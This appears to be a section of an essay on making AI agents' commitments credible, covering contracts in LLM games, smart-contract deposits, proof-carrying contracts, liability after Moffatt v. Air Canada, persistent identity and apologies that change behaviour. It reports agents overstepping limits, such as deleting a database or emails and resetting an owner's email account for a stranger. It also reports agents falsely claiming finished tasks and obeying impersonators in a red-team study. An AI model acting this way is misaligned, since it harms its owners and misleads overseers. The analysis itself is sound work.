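Under a contract, players agree beforehand on payments that depend on their actions. In the standard donation game, Ann and Ben could agree that anyone who defects on a cooperating partner pays that partner 1.5. If Ann cooperates, Ben then earns 0.5 by defecting and 1 by cooperating. If she defects, he earns 0 by defecting and 0.5 by cooperating. Any payment above 1 makes cooperation better for him in both cases.

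A mediator moves for any player who delegates the decision to it. Suppose it cooperates if both players delegate and defects if only one does. If Ann delegates, Ben earns 1 by delegating too and at most 0 by playing for himself. If she doesn't, the mediator defects for him, so he never does worse by delegating.

The researchers compared these devices with repetition, where agents kept the same partner, and reputation, where they changed partners every round but saw the new partner's record. In the table, 0 is what players earn if everyone defects and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates.

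| Device | All six models equally common | After the more successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including the records of earlier partners | 0.23 | – |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | – |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earned more became more common. Scores rose because models that handled a device badly, such as GPT-4o, nearly disappeared, not because any model learned.

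Each agent proposed a contract or mediator, and all of them voted on which to use. One good proposal was often enough, and in the shared-fund game 94 per cent of the proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the others did. But the gains were uneven. Under contracts, Claude averaged 0.56 while one version of Gemini averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had simply cooperated. This is possible because contracts can move earnings between players, so Ann has reason to be careful about signing one that an agent has drafted.

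Reputation may have worked poorly because the agents saw only a list of past moves, with no rule for judging them. The agents cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record. In Krellner and Han's model, where reputation worked well, everyone used one simple rule, judging players by whether they had kept their commitments.

Contracts between artificial agents are older than LLM agents. In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) added them to games between agents that learn by trial and error. They proved that if the agents can observe the whole state of the game and have a wide enough choice of contracts, self-interested play always leads to the highest total payoff. According to Tewolde and colleagues, such contracts can still divide that total very unequally.

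In both studies the software running the game collected every payment, so the enforcement probability p was 1. The scores show that LLM agents can write and use contracts when enforcement is certain. Neither study included people, although contracts might help most in one-off games between people and machines, where they would make cheating the agent unprofitable.

### Money held in advance

Outside an experiment, someone has to collect the payment. *The Agent Economy* (2026) points out that nobody can take an agent to court, and proposes using smart contracts instead. A smart contract is a program that holds money and releases it when certain conditions are met. It runs on a blockchain, a shared record that no single company controls. For example, an agent that hires another to run a computation deposits the fee, and the program pays the second agent once it submits proof that it has finished.

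A deposit helps because a cheat can't refuse to hand over money it no longer holds. The chance that Ann receives her compensation then depends only on whether someone notices the breach and can prove it. If someone does so 80 per cent of the time, a deposit of 1.5 is enough in the standard commitment game, whereas a compensation of 4 is not enough if the cheat pays it only one time in five.

*Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a deposit to cover accidents like the one in which Replit's agent deleted Jason Lemkin's database. Before the agent acts, the company operating it deposits money and sets what the agent may touch, how to repair any damage and how to calculate the payment. If the agent deletes too many rows from a database, the system restores what it can from a backup. It then pays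 for the rows still missing and the time the database was down, up to $1,000 in the main example.

The system pays automatically only if someone other than the operator supplies the evidence, such as a record signed by the company hosting the database. If only the operator's software has signed the record, the claim goes to an arbitrator. In the researchers' trials with real database and file-storage software, all the records were signed only by the operator's software, so the trials did not show whether automatic payment would work with an outside host.

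In a simulated test, the system left 2,470 units of uncompensated harm, compared with 5,000 from checking permissions and restoring backups alone. Slightly more than half of that reduction came from blocking some of the agent's actions, and the rest from payouts. An ordinary deposit held by a single company did exactly as well. The researchers argue for a blockchain because neither side controls the money, nobody can refuse to pay or block a challenge, and the record of past claims remains even if the operator no longer exists.

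Customers may exaggerate the damage, so someone also has to check their claims. Anyone can challenge a claim by staking money on it being false. If each side stakes $100 and investigating costs $10, a challenge is worthwhile only if the challenger thinks the claim is more than 55 per cent likely to be false. In simulations where customers inflated their claims and nobody challenged them, losses rose about fivefold.

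Two further weaknesses matter for agents that make many small promises. Settling a single claim would cost $278, more than a quarter of the maximum payment, at the transaction fees the researchers assumed for one network. A deposit ten times the maximum payment covers only about ten large claims at once, so a software update that made every copy of an agent fail on the same day could exhaust it.

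### Promises that are too vague to check

Releasing a deposit fairly requires knowing whether the agent kept its promise. The mail server's records make it easy to check a promise not to delete emails without approval, but if the agent promises to be more careful, the user and the company could disagree about whether almost any later mistake broke that promise. Bindschaedler and colleagues also exclude harms that nobody can limit or measure in advance, such as leaked private data and damage to someone's reputation. For these they recommend requiring a person's approval before the agent acts.

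Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, propose stopping the agent before it breaks an agreement. To use a tool, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action respects the agreed terms. A separate program checks the proof and blocks the action if the proof fails. The agent does the hard part, because finding a proof is much harder than checking one. The user has to trust only the checker and the description of what each tool does.

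In their example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book three nights in hotels and obtain a visa. The agent may spend at most €2,000 and book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. It first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, but the hotel has no rating, so there is no valid proof that the booking meets the family's conditions. The agent requests a rating and gets a 5. When it asks again, it gets the same recorded 5. The agency receives its €300 fee only when the agent proves that it has made the bookings and that the visa has come through. If that hasn't happened after 30 days, the family gets the money back.

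Whether a hotel is good enough for a family is a matter of judgement, so the parties agree beforehand on an AI model and a prompt, and treat the model's rating as final. A program can then check a promise that would otherwise be vague, but a hotel could write its description to get a higher rating. The agreement may also omit a necessary condition. If it required a flight and a hotel but not matching dates, the agent could meet every term and still ruin the trip.

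Ciliberto and colleagues proved that the terms hold even if the agent is malicious, as long as their assumptions about the checker and the tools are true. They have not tested whether agents can find the proofs fast enough for everyday work. Even a much simpler check on the delete command would have helped Summer Yue, because it would have stayed in place when OpenClaw's summary dropped her instruction. She would have been relying on the check, so the sincerity of the agent's apology would have mattered much less.

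### Rewards for joining and keeping commitments

The agency's fee works as a reward for keeping the agreement. In Han's model of commitments between two players, rewards from an institution sustained cooperation over a wider range of arrangement costs than fines did. Flores and Han (2024) compared rewards and fines in *Evolution of commitment in the spatial Public Goods Game through institutional incentives*, using groups of five in which an agreement took effect only if enough members signed it.

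Fines increased cooperation most when all or nearly all of the group had to sign. When only a few signatures were needed, only players who never signed survived in the simulations, so there was nobody to fine. Rewards produced a lot of cooperation regardless of how many signatures were needed.

A marketplace where AI agents offer their services could act as such an institution and fund the rewards from its fees. Rewards for joining would need care, because in the earlier models, paying people just to sign attracted some who then defected or left. An AI agent could sign thousands of agreements in a day to collect the money. Paying most of the reward after the agent has delivered would avoid this. However, these models contain no AI agents. A reward will change an agent's behaviour only if it reaches someone who decides how the agent behaves.

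### Commitment by readable code

Programs could in principle make a kind of commitment that people can't, by letting the other side read their code. Game theorists call the result a program equilibrium, after a 2004 paper by the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz. Suppose Ann and Ben each write a program to play the donation game, and each program can read the other's code before it moves. Both write: "If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect."

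Both programs cooperate, and Ann and Ben earn 1 each. If Ben instead submits a program that always defects, Ann's program detects the difference and defects too, so he earns 0. Neither player can gain by changing programs, even though they play only once and nobody holds a deposit. But a single extra space in Ben's program would make the two programs different, and both would defect even though Ann and Ben meant to cooperate. Tewolde and colleagues list games with readable code among the devices they have yet to test.

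A person dealing with a deployed model can't use this method. The model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training, and nobody can tell from them whether it will keep a particular promise. Many companies don't publish these numbers anyway. Ciliberto and colleagues describe a way for both parties to confirm which software a machine is running, but Ann could confirm which model it is and still not know what it will do.

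An agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions and memory, which can change after Ann has looked at them. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, tested OpenClaw agents that could rewrite their own operating instructions. Ann also has no code to show the agent, so its cooperation can't depend on reading hers.

### Holding the company to the agent's word

An agent has no assets for a court to seize, but the company behind it does. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt used Air Canada's website to book flights after a grandmother's death. The airline's chatbot told Moffatt that passengers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. Another page on the site ruled out applications after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund.

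In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. It found that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. It also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, so Moffatt did not have to show that a chatbot can make a promise.

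The airline had to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, of which 650.88 was the difference between what Moffatt had paid and the reduced fares. That fully compensated Moffatt, but it is a weak deterrent. If a company overcharged many customers by similar amounts and compensated only those who claimed, it would lose money only if more than about four in five did, leaving aside its own legal costs and the bad publicity. Many people would give up sooner than Moffatt, who waited 15 months for the decision. Nothing in the decision suggests that Air Canada misled anyone on purpose, but the same calculation applies to a company deciding how much to spend on making its chatbot accurate.

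Business Law Today notes that this was not a court decision, but calls it a helpful reminder that companies remain liable for what their AI tools do. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, and the case concerned a wrong answer rather than something an agent did on its own. Liability is harder to assign when there is no seller. OpenClaw is free software that people run themselves, so it isn't obvious whom Yue could have asked for compensation.

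### An identity that an agent can't shed

A bad reputation could be the penalty for broken promises that are too small to claim for. But *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that this requires persistent identity, because an agent with a bad record could otherwise return under a new name. In the earlier example based on Krellner and Han's model, a cheat who changed identity after every broken promise earned 1 more each time than an honest player. A registration fee of more than 1 for each new identity would remove that advantage. An honest agent would pay the fee only once and could spread it over its dealings with all later partners.

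The agent's name should also stay attached to whoever can pay for its mistakes and correct them, usually the company. Otherwise the company could retire an agent with a bad record and release the same software under another name.

Identities also have to be hard to fake. In February 2026, Shapira and colleagues had 20 researchers spend two weeks trying to break OpenClaw agents that had email accounts, chat and lasting memory. The agents were vulnerable to people posing as someone else, and some obeyed people who were not their owners. In several cases an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the system showed otherwise. An agent's own account of whether it kept its promises is therefore a poor basis for its reputation.

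One of these agents agreed to keep a secret for a researcher who was not its owner. She then pressed it to delete the email containing the secret. It had no tool for deleting emails, so with her approval it reset its own email account and lost access to its mail. It harmed the person it worked for in order to keep its word to a stranger. An agent that keeps every promise is not much use to its owner if anyone can get it to make one.

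Work on standards has only begun. According to Shapira and colleagues, the US standards agency NIST named agent identity as a priority when it announced its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026.

### Apologies that change the agent

An apology would be worth more if the agent's software changed its behaviour every time it apologised. Harland, Dazeley and colleagues (2023), in *AI apology*, built this link into a simulated household robot, using a method they call Act-Assess-Apologise. The robot had to collect rubbish and return home, but the researchers arranged the room so that it couldn't do this without either leaving a table out of place or running over the cat's tail, both of which could upset its user.

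1. The robot acts according to its current priorities.
2. It checks whether the user is upset and whether one of the harms on its list has just occurred. If both are true, it takes the blame.
3. It apologises by naming the harm and saying that it will avoid it in future, and it gives avoiding that harm a higher priority.

The robot had learned several ways of doing the job during training, so when the priorities changed, it switched from one to another without further learning.

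In one room layout, the robot ran over the cat's tail almost every time at first. With a user who cared only about the cat, it typically apologised once and then avoided the cat in nearly every later run. It left the table out of place instead, which this user didn't mind. With a user who cared about both the cat and the table, it kept running over the cat and apologised in all 800 runs. However, the method makes a robot that repeats a harm admit that it can't improve, which is more useful to the user than another promise because they know what to expect.

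In the other layout, a user who cared about the table often got what they wanted only because the robot stopped collecting the rubbish. An agent that does nothing can still keep a promise not to cause harm, so Ann should also check whether it still does its job.

The robot's apologies are not costly, but they make the harmful behaviour rarer, as costly apologies do in the evolutionary models. The test was made easier by using a simulated user whose mood the robot could read perfectly. Real users get upset for reasons that have nothing to do with the agent, and some might pretend to be upset once they noticed that this changed the agent's priorities. In *Adaptive Alignment*, Harland, Dazeley and colleagues have since proposed using the same kind of adjustment to keep up with users whose preferences change.

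Any other agent could produce the same words, so Ann has to see the change itself. *AI Apology*, a research review by Harland, Dazeley and colleagues (2024), lists 12 parts of an apology, including following through on the promised reform and repair. In its example, a waiter looking at his phone spills coffee on a customer's book. He follows through by replacing the book and putting the phone away.

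A user could ask an agent to show that it keeps a commitment before trusting it with anything important. For example, Yue could have given OpenClaw a copy of her inbox, large enough to make it compress its memory again, and checked whether it still asked before deleting anything.
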